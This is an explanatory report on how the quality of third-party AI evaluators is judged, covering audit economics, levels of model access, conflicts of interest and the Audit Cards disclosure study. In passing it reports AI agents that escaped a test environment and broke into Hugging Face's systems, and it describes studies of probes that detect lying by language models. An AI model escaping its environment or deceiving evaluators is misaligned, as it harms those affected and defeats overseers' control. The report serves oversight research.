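# How the Quality of Third-Party AI Evaluators Is Judged, and What Disclosing Their Training and Methods Would Change

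## The AI audit market and why evaluator quality is hard to see

In third-party AI evaluation, people outside the company that built an AI system test it and check claims about it. The field has developed mostly around the largest general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Businesses, insurers, regulators and the public want to know how safe these models are but cannot easily find out for themselves. A small number of specialist organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, do much of the work, alongside government bodies like the UK's AI Security Institute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that probably only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluation of the most advanced models.

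Readers of these organisations' reports have to trust the evaluator as well as the model, but they have little evidence for judging the evaluator. Most rely on its reputation. Whether a good reputation is enough depends a lot on how the evaluation market works.

### Who does the work and who pays

A developer builds an AI model and controls access to it. An evaluator tests the model or checks the developer's claims about it. A relying party, such as a hospital choosing a chatbot or an insurer writing a policy on one, acts on the findings without having done the work itself. Unlike in most markets, the party that pays for the service is often not the one that wants it done well. According to Brundage and colleagues, AI assessment organisations generally depend on a combination of philanthropy and payments from developers. A developer can therefore pay for a report about itself while controlling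 access to the evidence.

An evaluation is a test or measurement, while an audit is a formal assessment against a stated claim, rule or standard, though people use both terms loosely. An audit may rest on one or more evaluations. For example, an outsider might run an evaluation and find that a model solves 40% of a set of hacking exercises. It becomes an audit if the outsider then checks whether the developer kept its promise to hold back any model that scores above 30%.

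At least four kinds of work go by these names. In model testing, an evaluator gives a model questions and tasks to see what it can do or tends to do. In a risk-report review, the evaluator reads the developer's written case that a model is safe and asks whether the evidence supports it, as METR did for a report by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, on the risk of sabotage by its models. In a bias audit, the evaluator compares how a system treats different groups, such as men and women applying for a job. In management-system certification, a certifier checks that a company has the procedures a standard requires, and barely examines the model itself. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) describes such certification as formal recognition that often follows an audit.

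These jobs require quite different skills. A firm that has checked information-security procedures for decades may have nobody who can get dangerous chemistry information out of a model trained to refuse such requests. Brundage and colleagues found that conventional security auditing was mature and widespread, while AI-specific security assessment was far less developed. A good reputation in one kind of work is therefore weak evidence of skill in another, though it is unclear whether buyers treat it that way.

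Thorough work is also expensive. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. An evaluator working at the lowest level, which they regard as the peak of current practice, typically spends a few weeks and relies heavily on what the company says. They guess, with very high uncertainty, that this costs $300,000 to $600,000. An evaluator working at the next level spends months and draws conclusions mainly from evidence it has gathered itself, for $1 million or more. Audits at the top two levels might cost several million dollars a year, and nobody could deliver them as of January 2026.

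### What access lets an evaluator conclude

With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs to a model and see its outputs, much as a customer can. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer). Brundage and colleagues add a separate category, "outside-the-box", for material such as training data, source code, logs and internal documents.

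The labels for levels of access are somewhat inconsistent. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that black-box access sometimes includes the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Brundage and colleagues class access to the chain of thought as grey-box. Two evaluators could therefore see the same material and report different levels of access.

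The main danger with thin access is a false negative, in which the evaluator misses a dangerous ability that the model has. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. It may not know how, it may know but have learned to refuse, or a separate filter may be blocking the answer. In the last two cases, someone more persistent might still get the answer. An evaluator working with the public product sees the same refusal in all three cases. Access to a version of the model without safeguards, or to its chain of thought, would help the evaluator tell them apart.

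Time limits also weaken evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Brundage and colleagues describe software faults that appear only after hours of testing, and developers that invalidate earlier results by updating a model partway through. An evaluator that finds no problems can honestly report only that it found none with the access and time it had. If it does find bad behaviour, the model may still be capable of worse.

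Outside evaluators can face tight limits even after a serious incident. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR carried out the only outside investigation. Goyal, Cen and Ho report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven pre-agreed questions. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from what they wrote.

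*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a solid academic consensus that deeper access allows more outside scrutiny. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much more, and their results complicate the case for giving evaluators as much access as possible. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor. They varied how far into the audited model a probe could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was, with size standing in for computing power.

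In a fairness audit of 1,650 small classifiers built for the test, the probe estimated how far each classifier's average predictions differed between two groups. Seeing inside the classifier cut the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs, so the auditor mostly needs more outputs.

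A dishonest developer, who answered some of the auditor's queries with the model's response to a different input, was harder to catch. A probe given only the model's final yes-or-no prediction did no better than a coin toss, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Detection improved as the probe was given earlier layers too, and the layer nearest the input added a useful amount even when the probe already had the later ones.

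Results for lie detection in four large language models fell in between. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of lies from honest replies. A probe with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it scored with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer it reached 0.98, and further layers added little. At the highest setting of access and data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies the probes had not trained on, and for one kind of lie, extra access made detection worse.

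Three laboratory tasks cannot represent every audit, and testing a model for biological-weapons knowledge is a different task from any of them. Still, the results count against ranking evaluators by the access they get. An evaluator with black-box access and a large query budget may be well equipped to audit for bias but very poor at detecting that a developer is faking its answers. To judge an evaluator's work, a reader needs to know what question it was trying to answer, what access it had and how much testing it did. Without all three, it is hard to tell whether the evaluator was weak or had too little access or testing.

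### A service whose quality the buyer cannot check

Economists use the term "credence good" for a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even afterwards. Car repair is the usual example, because the owner can tell that the car runs but never learns whether it needed the new part.

An AI audit fits this description well. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model gives no real help with cyberattacks, and a year passes without incident. The evaluator may have tested thoroughly and been right. Or it may have run a stock set of questions in an afternoon and got lucky, because the model was harmless, nobody tried to misuse it, or somebody did and no one traced the attack back to the model. By then the developer has probably replaced the model, and few people will go back to check.

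*The Graded Kilobyte* (2026), a paper on markets for AI computing services, treats expert judgement as a credence good and names reputation, competition and having something to lose as the usual remedies. The experts it describes choose which AI model should handle each of a customer's requests. Their customers can at least see whether costs fall, and can switch if they don't, but buyers of safety audits have no comparable monthly bill to check. The paper also concedes that a bad expert's customers may never find out, and that the market lost confidence in the credit-rating agencies too late.

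Repetition does not help audit buyers much either, though it helps buyers in many other markets. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) describes an experiment in which people choose among AI systems of hidden quality and, when nothing is disclosed, learn by using them over many trials. A company that commissions one safety audit a year has too few trials to learn this way.

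George Akerlof worked out in 1970 what hidden quality can do to a market. His example was second-hand cars, where the seller knows whether the car is a "lemon" and the buyer does not. The same argument works for evaluators, with invented figures:

| | Rigorous evaluator | Superficial evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the market | Half | Half |
| Cost of doing an audit | $500,000 | $80,000 |
| Worth of the audit to the buyer | $700,000 | $100,000 |

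If buyers could tell rigorous audits from superficial ones, each rigorous audit would create $200,000 of value beyond its cost. A buyer who cannot tell them apart is equally likely to get an audit worth $700,000 or one worth $100,000, and will offer at most the average, $400,000. That is less than a rigorous audit costs, so rigorous evaluators leave the market or start doing superficial work. Buyers then realise that only superficial audits are left and offer no more than $100,000. Many audits may still be sold at that price, but the value that rigorous audits would have created is lost.

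With these figures, the average reaches $500,000 only if at least two-thirds of evaluators are rigorous. Even then the mix is precarious, because a superficial evaluator makes a profit of $420,000 on every audit at that price, which will draw more of them into the market.

Unlike the buyer in Akerlof's model, a developer buying an AI audit may not want quality. The developer may know quite well how thorough the audit was, since its own staff answered the questions, but the parties relying on the audit can't tell. They therefore can't reward rigour with more sales or cheaper insurance, and without those rewards the developer has no commercial reason to pay extra for it. A developer that mainly wants a clean report might even prefer a superficial audit at the same price.

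### When reputation is enough

The standard answer to all this is reputation. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in 1981 that a firm will keep its quality up when it stands to lose more in future business than it gains by cutting corners now. Roughly, good work pays if:

chance of exposure × value of future business > saving from poor work

If an evaluator can save $200,000 by doing a poor job but would lose $3 million of future business if exposed, the chance of exposure has to be at least 200,000 ÷ 3,000,000, or about 6.7%, to remove the financial incentive to do a poor job.

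For careless work to be exposed, the model must have a serious flaw that the evaluator misses, the flaw must cause visible trouble, and somebody must connect the trouble to the audit. Suppose one audited model in twenty has such a flaw, and half of the missed flaws are eventually traced to the audit. The chance of exposure is then 2.5%, so the careless evaluator saves $200,000 and expects to lose $75,000. A newcomer with only $1 million of future business at stake has even less financial reason to be careful, because good work would not pay unless the chance of exposure reached 20%.

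Anything that makes bad work easier to catch improves these odds directly. If an evaluator publishes its methods in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test, others can expose bad work without waiting for a disaster. This is probably the best economic argument for disclosing methods, but it holds only if somebody has the access and the money to repeat the test.

Evaluators have to worry about the developer as well as the public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that outside evaluators need both access to the important models and the developers' permission to assess them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes outside evaluation as relying on the goodwill of a few companies. A developer can refuse access even to a government. In September 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety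 review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing.

Voluntary access adds another cost to honest evaluation. Suppose a frank, critical report carries a 10% chance of losing the evaluator its access, and that access is worth $2 million in future work. Candour then has an expected cost of $200,000, on top of the $200,000 cost of careful work. The chance of exposure needed for honesty to pay doubles to 13.3%.

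An evaluator that specialises in the most advanced models may depend on two or three developers for nearly all its future work. Its public reputation then helps it mainly to the extent that those developers care about it. They do care somewhat, because a favourable report is worth very little if everyone thinks the evaluator is unwilling to criticise developers. This gives a developer a reason to tolerate some criticism. How much is unclear, but it presumably depends on how embarrassing the finding is and how close the release date is.

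### What goes wrong when access is voluntary

The most direct failure is that evaluators hold back criticism. Brundage and colleagues describe an implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardise continued access, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that evaluators may soften findings if they depend on the developer for future work or grow close to its staff. It recommends that the two sides agree on access rights before a review begins, so that the developer cannot cut access once the evaluator starts finding problems. The evidence shows little beyond this pressure, since an evaluator that gave in to it would be unlikely to say so.

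Refusing developers' money makes an evaluator more independent, but personal ties can remain. METR says it takes no funding from the leading AI companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics objected to one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident being married to a researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that the appointment came after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that former employees of these companies are well suited to evaluating their models. Both points seem right, but outsiders still can't tell how much the ties matter.

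Developers can also shop for a lenient evaluator. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets* (2026) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out their reviews. Suppose each of five evaluators has a 30% chance of passing a model it should fail. The chance that at least one would pass it is 83%. A few preliminary conversations about methods and likely concerns may be enough for the developer to find the lenient one without commissioning all five. The relying party sees one favourable report and never hears about the other conversations. As a partial remedy, Brundage and colleagues suggest replacing the confidential, individually negotiated contracts that are now normal with standard terms of engagement.

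Selective publication produces the same effect after the work is finished, and it can mislead readers even when the evaluator has done nothing wrong. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) gives the example of Meta, which privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models' answers, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would still land about two standard deviations above the average, and a reader who saw only that score would overestimate the model. *AI Governance through Markets* draws on a catalogue of 43 "questionable research practices" that misrepresent what AI systems can do without amounting to outright misconduct.

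In safety reviews, the dispute is over what the evaluator may publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon said something similar. A few weeks later Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over publication. They were worried, reasonably, that findings could reveal trade secrets. But another person with experience of such dealings told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can overlap with the information a reader needs to judge the risk. Where it does, redactions will tend to remove what the reader needs.

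New evaluators need a track record to get access, but they can't build one without access. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied this problem far from the centre of the industry, in twelve African evaluation projects. They recorded who decided what to test and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and model access. They count an evaluation as independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and results, and can publish without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure supplier. They hold that independence also requires the ability to run and repeat tests, and an institution that lasts.

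Only two of the twelve projects, Uganda's Sunbird AI and South Africa's SAfriSenti, had both kinds of control, and only they reached a high degree of independence. Projects that controlled a test's design but not what it ran on reached partial independence at most. Adan and colleagues admit that this link is partly built into their definitions, and twelve projects is a small sample. None of the twelve had funding or access secure enough to keep testing new models as they came out.

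To see whether money alone explained this, Adan and colleagues looked at three joint testing exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes, whose members are mostly rich countries. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Two members, Kenya and Canada, have no documented role in running models in any of them. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's staff wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing and co-authored the report, but the lead institute ran those tasks and scored them with its own tools. An organisation's name on a published evaluation is therefore poor evidence that it could have done the evaluation alone. Relying parties who treat past participation as a credential should probably ask what the participant did.

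Finally, there is too little testing overall. An audit that costs $1 million might be worth $400,000 to the developer in extra sales and $5 million to everyone who would suffer if the model went wrong. The developer turns it down, and no single member of the public has enough at stake to pay instead. A careful developer that buys the audit anyway has higher costs than its careless competitors. A shortage of willing people does not seem to be the main obstacle, at least for simpler work, since *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* counts thousands of individuals ready to help assess risks. The testing that does happen also tends to focus on what helps sell the model. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations take a "performance-only view" and leave out, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities.

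### Why silence does not give bad evaluators away

It seems a good evaluator could solve this problem by showing people how good it is. In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that when disclosure is truthful, cheap and expected, people take silence as a sign of low quality, so nearly everyone discloses without a law requiring it.

Suppose four evaluators' audits are worth $700,000, $500,000, $300,000 and $100,000. If none discloses its quality, buyers value each audit at the average, $400,000. The best evaluator gains by proving its quality, so it discloses. The average of the remaining three is $300,000, so the $500,000 evaluator gains by disclosing too. That leaves an average of $200,000, so the $300,000 evaluator also discloses. Only the worst evaluator stays silent, and buyers can infer that its audits are worth $100,000.

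Brundage and colleagues would apply similar reasoning to developers, with the auditor drawing an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. For evaluators, though, most of the conditions this reasoning depends on seem doubtful.

- Evaluators must be unable to lie. A reader can check that an evaluator employs a biologist with a doctorate. It is much harder to check that the biologist had good training in testing AI models, and vague claims of "deep expertise" cost nothing.
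- Disclosure must be cheap. If an evaluator publishes its test questions, developers can train models on them and the test is ruined, and in biology the questions may be dangerous in themselves. Suppose disclosure costs each of the four evaluators $150,000. The $300,000 evaluator would now gain only $100,000 by speaking up, so it stays quiet alongside the worst one, and buyers can no longer tell which is which.
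- Evaluators must be free to speak. Many work under confidential contracts. Brundage and colleagues observe that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming who did them. Silence of that sort reflects the developer's policy and carries no information about the evaluator.
- Evaluators must know how good they are. In a young field where mistakes rarely come to light, a superficial evaluator may sincerely believe that it is rigorous.
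- Readers must understand what they are told. A hospital administrator may not know whether 200 queries is a lot.
- Readers must expect disclosure, and notice when it is missing.

That last condition, expectation, fails at present because every report has a different layout and covers different things, so nobody notices when one omits who did the testing or how they learned to do it. The US telecommunications agency NTIA made a similar argument in *Independent Evaluations* (2024). It argued that where benchmarks vary and audits differ in scope and method, disclosing both matters more because readers otherwise cannot compare audits. Expectation may also be the easiest of these conditions to fix, since it needs little more than a common form with a space for each item, which would make omissions visible.

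## The Audit Cards study: what evaluation reports say about their evaluators

In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Reuel and colleagues proposed that every AI evaluation come with a structured statement of who did the work, how they did it, what access they had and on what terms. Evaluators could publish this card separately or include the same information in an existing report. To decide what the card should cover, the researchers coded the reporting recommendations in 25 earlier papers. They then scored 20 published evaluation reports against the card, checked 21 laws, standards and company policies for similar requirements, and interviewed 10 experts.

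The study is good evidence that readers learn very little about evaluators from evaluation reports. It is much weaker evidence that fuller reporting would lead to better evaluations, because the researchers did not measure the quality of the evaluations.

### What the card asks

The checklist has about 70 questions, and Staufer and colleagues do not expect evaluators to answer all of them every time. Many concern the test itself, such as which version of the model the evaluators examined and how to read the scores. The questions that bear most directly on the evaluator's quality are these:

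- Expertise: what relevant knowledge the evaluators have, whether they have tested similar systems, whether they hold any accreditation, and whether they had training for this particular evaluation.
- Selection: how someone found and chose the evaluators, by what criteria, whether there was an open call, and whether an independent party took part in the choice.
- Conflicts of interest: what ties the evaluators have to the developer, including past payments and any financial stake in the system.
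- Pay and contract terms: whether they earn a fixed fee or an hourly rate, whether any of it depends on performance, whether they gain anything by finding flaws, and whether a non-disclosure agreement limits what they can publish.
- Access and resources: how far into the model they could see, what was off limits, and how much time, staff and computing power they had.

Training gets less attention than the rest. Before settling on the final card, Staufer and colleagues coded each of the 25 papers for 24 possible items, marking each item as central to the paper's argument, minor or absent. One item was whether the developer had trained the evaluators to test its model. This was central in only one paper, Gabriel Mukobi's *Reasons to Doubt the Impact of AI Risk Evaluations* (2024), and minor in four. The evaluator's level of access was central in ten papers, the evaluators' expertise in five,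 and their pay and contracts in three.

The low count may only mean that few people have thought about the question. The reading list was also partly hand-picked, since the first search found just eight relevant papers and the researchers then widened the search to neighbouring fields.

It matters who provides the training. A developer's engineers know how to get the best performance out of their model, so evaluators they have trained may be less likely to underestimate it. But the engineers can also steer evaluators, perhaps without meaning to, towards tests the model passes. The final checklist includes a question about any training specific to the evaluation, "internal or external", but not about whether the developer gave it. That question is the last of the five on expertise, in a list ordered from most to least important.

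Researchers in a neighbouring field had asked for this information earlier. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) provides a template for experiments in which people judge computer-generated text. It includes questions about how the researchers recruited the judges, what training or practice they gave them, whether they paid them and whether they already knew them. These judges are closer to research participants than to professional evaluators, but the template suggests that questions about training and recruitment are fairly ordinary.

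### What the 20 reports disclosed

The 20 reports came out between October 2023 and February 2025 and covered some of the most advanced models of the time. Some were developers' accounts of their own models, and others came from outside evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. For each part of the card, Staufer and colleagues gave a report 2 for comprehensive information, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none. Their published scores can be split by who wrote the report:

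| Part of the card | Average, all 20 reports | 7 by outside evaluators | 13 by developers | Reports with any information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 20 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 | 1.14 | 1.15 | 20 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 12 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 7 |
| Integrity of the process | 0.15 | 0 | 0.23 | 3 |

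Every report explained the test to some degree, but the reports gave much less information about the evaluators. Twelve described the evaluators' expertise, and only three described their background, which includes their track record. Seven covered access, computing power or time. Only three covered selection, conflicts of interest or contracts.

Even those three reports mostly described their human baselines, the people hired to attempt the same tasks so that readers can compare the model with them, and gave less detail about the team that ran the evaluation. All three were developers' own reports. None of the seven reports by outside evaluators scored anything on integrity, although readers have most reason to ask an outside evaluator who chose it and who paid. Seven reports from a handful of organisations is a small sample, but these organisations do much of the best-known work in the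 field.

The scores measure only openness. A report that disclosed that nobody had reviewed the findings, and justified this, could earn full marks for review. Google's paper on its own Gemini 1.5 model had the highest overall average, 1.44, while METR's three reports scored between 0.78 and 0.89. This gap doesn't show that Google's paper was more reliable than METR's work. Google's three other documents scored between 0.56 and 1.00, so the amount of context disclosed varied a lot even within one company.

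Academic writing on AI audits is no clearer about who does them. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on system integration audits, which examine how an AI system works with other components and with its surroundings. Only 44.8% used the word "auditor", and most of those gave no position, qualifications or skills for the auditor. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. About two-thirds of the documents proposed an audit method without applying an existing one, which may explain some of the vagueness. The searches ended in November 2024, so the review describes roughly the same period as the 20 reports.

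### Why evaluators disclose so little

One reason is that hardly anyone requires it. Of the 21 governance frameworks, 11 required or recommended information about who the evaluators were, eight about the integrity of the process, and two about access and resources. Six of the 21 were national or regional rules, including drafts and one US order that has since been repealed. Of those six, only the European Union's covered any of these three subjects.

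Even the EU seems to get too much credit. The draft code of practice that Staufer and colleagues examined called for checks on outside evaluators' conflicts of interest, but they note in an appendix that it did not require developers to include the results in their report to regulators.

The interviews suggest other reasons, but the evidence is limited. Staufer and colleagues left out two of the ten experts, who spoke off the record. The findings are therefore based on eight half-hour conversations, and several of the main points on one to three people.

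Three interviewees supported the finding that people judge evaluators informally, by reputation and impressions of their work. One designs and writes evaluations at an outside organisation, and two are policy researchers. Only one person, who builds evaluations at an AI developer, explained why reports leave out selection, training and reporting methods. This person said that writers lack time or believe the technical details already show how good the evaluation is.

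The second belief is reasonable for some tests. If an evaluator publishes every question, setting and scoring rule of a multiple-choice test, and anyone can query the model, it hardly matters who ran the test first. The belief is much less reasonable for red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave by any means they can think of. Two red-teamers with the same written instructions may get very different results because one is more skilled. The belief also fails when only the evaluator had access to the version tested, because nobody else can repeat the work. Information about the people who ran a test is therefore most useful where the method is hardest to write down or repeat.

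Fuller reporting is harder because developers let outside evaluators in by choice, a point two interviewees supported. Staufer and colleagues argue that regulatory gaps and market failures must be addressed before evaluators can report more about selection and terms. They do not explain why, but presumably an evaluator that insists on publishing its contract terms may lose the work, just as it may for criticizing the developer, so none wants to go first. A standard card would help somewhat because the evaluator could present the request as routine, but the developer could still refuse.

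Readers may not be pressing hard for details about evaluators either. Two interviewees supported the finding that policymakers have little time and read evaluation reports only at a high level. The main users are other evaluators, and the field is so small that they can often judge a team's skill from knowing its members.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed developers about reporting on matters such as bias, privacy and energy use. They found that companies gave this reporting low priority unless it helped sell the product or meet a legal requirement. If the same is true of information about evaluators, getting a regulator or a large customer to ask for it will achieve more than persuading report writers that it matters.

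The Audit Cards interviewers planned to ask evaluation developers and managers how they currently train people, but the published findings do not describe that training. The study therefore shows that readers are told little about evaluators' training, but not whether evaluators receive much of it.

### Two reports with the same result

An invented example shows how a card could change a reader's mind. Two evaluators separately test the same model on 40 exercises in breaking into a computer network. Both report that the model failed all 40, and both conclude that it would be little help to an attacker. Without cards, the two reports look equally good. The cards read as follows:

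| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Two of four staff have spent years testing companies' network defences | Five software engineers with no security experience |
| Training | Two weeks in-house, practising on older models with known abilities | Half a day with the developer's staff |
| Access | Six weeks with a version that has no safeguards | Four days with the public version |
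| Selection | A university panel chose from five applicants | The developer chose |
| Pay | Fixed fee, in advance | Half the fee is due when the developer accepts the report |
| Publication | The developer may remove security-sensitive details | The developer must approve the whole text |

If the model is dangerous, the reader will hear about it only if the evaluator finds the dangerous ability and then reports it. The first three rows bear mainly on finding it, and the last three mainly on reporting it. Suppose the reader guesses that A would find a real danger 90% of the time and report it once found 90% of the time, while B would find it 50% of the time and report it 60% of the time. The chance of a warning is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% from A and 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% from B.

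Suppose also that the reader began by thinking there was a 30% chance the model was dangerous, and that neither evaluator ever raises a false alarm. After a favourable report, the chance that the model is dangerous is:

(0.30 × chance of no warning) ÷ (0.30 × chance of no warning + 0.70)

A misses 19% of dangerous models, so when it gives no warning, the chance that the model is dangerous is 0.057 ÷ 0.757, or about 8%. B misses 70%, so the chance is 0.21 ÷ 0.91, or about 23%. A reader who has no cards and thinks a report is equally likely to come from either kind of evaluator would estimate about 16% for both, trusting B too much and A too little. If an insurer would cover a model at 10% but not at 20%, seeing the cards would lead it to cover the model A evaluated and refuse the one B evaluated.

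The cards would matter much less if both evaluators had reported a successful break-in. Other people could examine the evidence of the attack, and B would have published bad news despite strong reasons not to. Information about the evaluator is mainly useful for interpreting favourable results, which developers most like to publicise.

However, neither card gives any of the percentages in this example. The reader had to infer a 90% chance of finding a danger from "years testing companies' network defences", and there is very little evidence on how to do that. Experienced network testers may be worse than expected at getting an AI model to perform at its best. A record of how often A had spotted known dangers in earlier tests would be much more informative than a list of its staff's qualifications, but the checklist has no item for one.

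### What a reader can infer and what nobody can check

The items on the card differ a lot in how much they tell a reader and in how easily an evaluator could mislead.

Methods are the easiest to check, provided someone else can get the same access. They also help explain why evaluators report different scores. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles about 100,000 published test results for AI models. In 181 cases, more than one organisation had reported the same measure for the same model and test, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, since the threshold doesn't account for random variation. But a reader who doesn't know the test settings can't tell whether one evaluator made a mistake or the evaluators ran the test differently.

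Access and time limit what an evaluator can find. The developer knows how much of each the evaluator had and could correct a false claim, but it has little reason to correct one that makes a favourable report look more thorough.

A reader can confirm an evaluator's degree or past employer, but will find it harder to judge how relevant that expertise is to the task. Staufer and colleagues also include social background, on the grounds that diverse evaluators may notice things others miss. That seems sensible for a study of how people use a chatbot, but less important for a test of network attacks.

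Training is probably the least informative item at present, because there is no standard course for a reader to compare it with. "Two weeks in-house" might mean excellent supervised practice or a pile of documents to read. By contrast, Davis and colleagues note that outside auditors working under US aviation certification must complete training in a specific quality-management standard, so a reader can look up what that training refers to. Disclosing AI evaluators' training would become much more useful once a recognised course or examination existed. Until then, it may be useful mainly for revealing that evaluators had no training, or that the developer provided it.

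How a developer selects its evaluator is important, but the evaluator may not know everything about that process. If the developer shopped around before picking a firm, the firm could fill in its card honestly without mentioning it. A signed statement from the developer listing whom it approached would provide the missing information, but the card does not require one.

Readers can judge from pay and contract terms how much pressure the evaluator was under, but not whether it gave in. These are also the details a confidentiality clause is most likely to cover. An evaluator bound by such a clause could at least say so, so that readers don't take its silence to mean there was nothing to report.

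Staufer and colleagues accept that verification is a problem, but reply that fraud exists in every field and that other fields deal with it through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action. This is true, but those fields usually have a regulator or professional body that can demand the records. Without one, the card works better against careless omissions than against deliberate lies. It would still do some good, because a specific false statement is easier to challenge later than a vague one.

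Privacy is an easier objection to meet. Staufer and colleagues suggest anonymising details of the evaluators' backgrounds and reporting them for the group. That works for a team of 30, but in a team of three, "one biologist with government experience" may identify somebody. Evaluators who study the risks of biological weapons or criminal hacking could have good reasons to stay anonymous. An outside body could confirm their credentials privately, though readers would then have to trust that body.

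The time needed to complete a card may be the most serious practical objection. An evaluator with less than a week to test a model will not want to spend a day of it answering 70 questions, and the burden is greatest for small organisations. Reuel, Chim and colleagues argue that checklists demand a lot of attention, duplicate work and have rarely caught on. A much shorter card would avoid most of these problems. Answers about staff, training and funding change slowly, so an evaluator could write them once, reuse them, and fill in only access, time, selection and contract terms for each job.

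The case for disclosing selection, training and methods seems fairly strong, mainly because a short card takes little effort to write and evaluators currently disclose almost none of this. But the case rests more on argument than on results, since none of these studies compared evaluations done with and without such disclosure. The closest real-world test comes from rules that made accountants disclose more about their audits.

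### Whether reporting has improved since

No later survey has repeated the Audit Cards scoring, so evidence about current disclosure has to come from studies that measured something slightly different. These studies suggest that some leading developers now name their outside evaluators and describe some of the terms they work under, while other developers disclose almost nothing.

The most relevant source is a late 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. It covers what eight developers disclosed, partly in survey answers, about outside safety testing of a recent model.

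| Developer | Outside evaluators named | Some of the terms disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nine | Two to three weeks' access at most; evaluators need approval to publish pre-release work |
| Anthropic | Two | Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai | One | Evaluators may publish without approval after release |
| Google DeepMind | None | Three to five weeks' access at most; evaluators receive pay for their time |
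| xAI | None | More than five weeks' access at most; evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | None | None |

This is more than most of the 20 earlier reports offered, particularly on time and publication rights. But five of the eight developers named nobody. Google DeepMind said it chose evaluators for their expertise, and disclosed that its own staff rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports. Only its entry mentions pay. No entry describes the evaluators' training.

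An evaluator's name can be useful even without further details, because readers can add what they already know. For example, OpenAI's nine evaluators included a team from Microsoft, and a reader who knows that Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI can take that into account.

Readers can learn little about an evaluation from the evaluator's name alone. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement. It found no information about outside testing for 23 of them and documented testing for only three, all from Anthropic or OpenAI. The business software company HubSpot disclosed that a firm called PacketLabs had tested its agent product by trying to break into it, but gave no methods or results, which leaves customers with little basis for judging the quality of the test.

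Broader measures of transparency look worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some companies did stop publishing things they had published before, but the drop exaggerates any real decline because the researchers kept only nine of the previous year's questions unchanged and made several others stricter. Two of the new questions are whether a developer discloses who evaluated its model before release and whether it discloses whom it hired to assess risks. As worded, neither covers how well qualified those people were.

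In the largest and most recent survey, Reuel, Chim and colleagues reported in June 2026 that 96.5% of the results they had collected lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. In the 180 cases where a developer and an outsider had both reported a score for the same model and test, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of those details on average and the developers supplied none. Outside evaluators were therefore more open about their methods than developers, but not by enough to help many readers.

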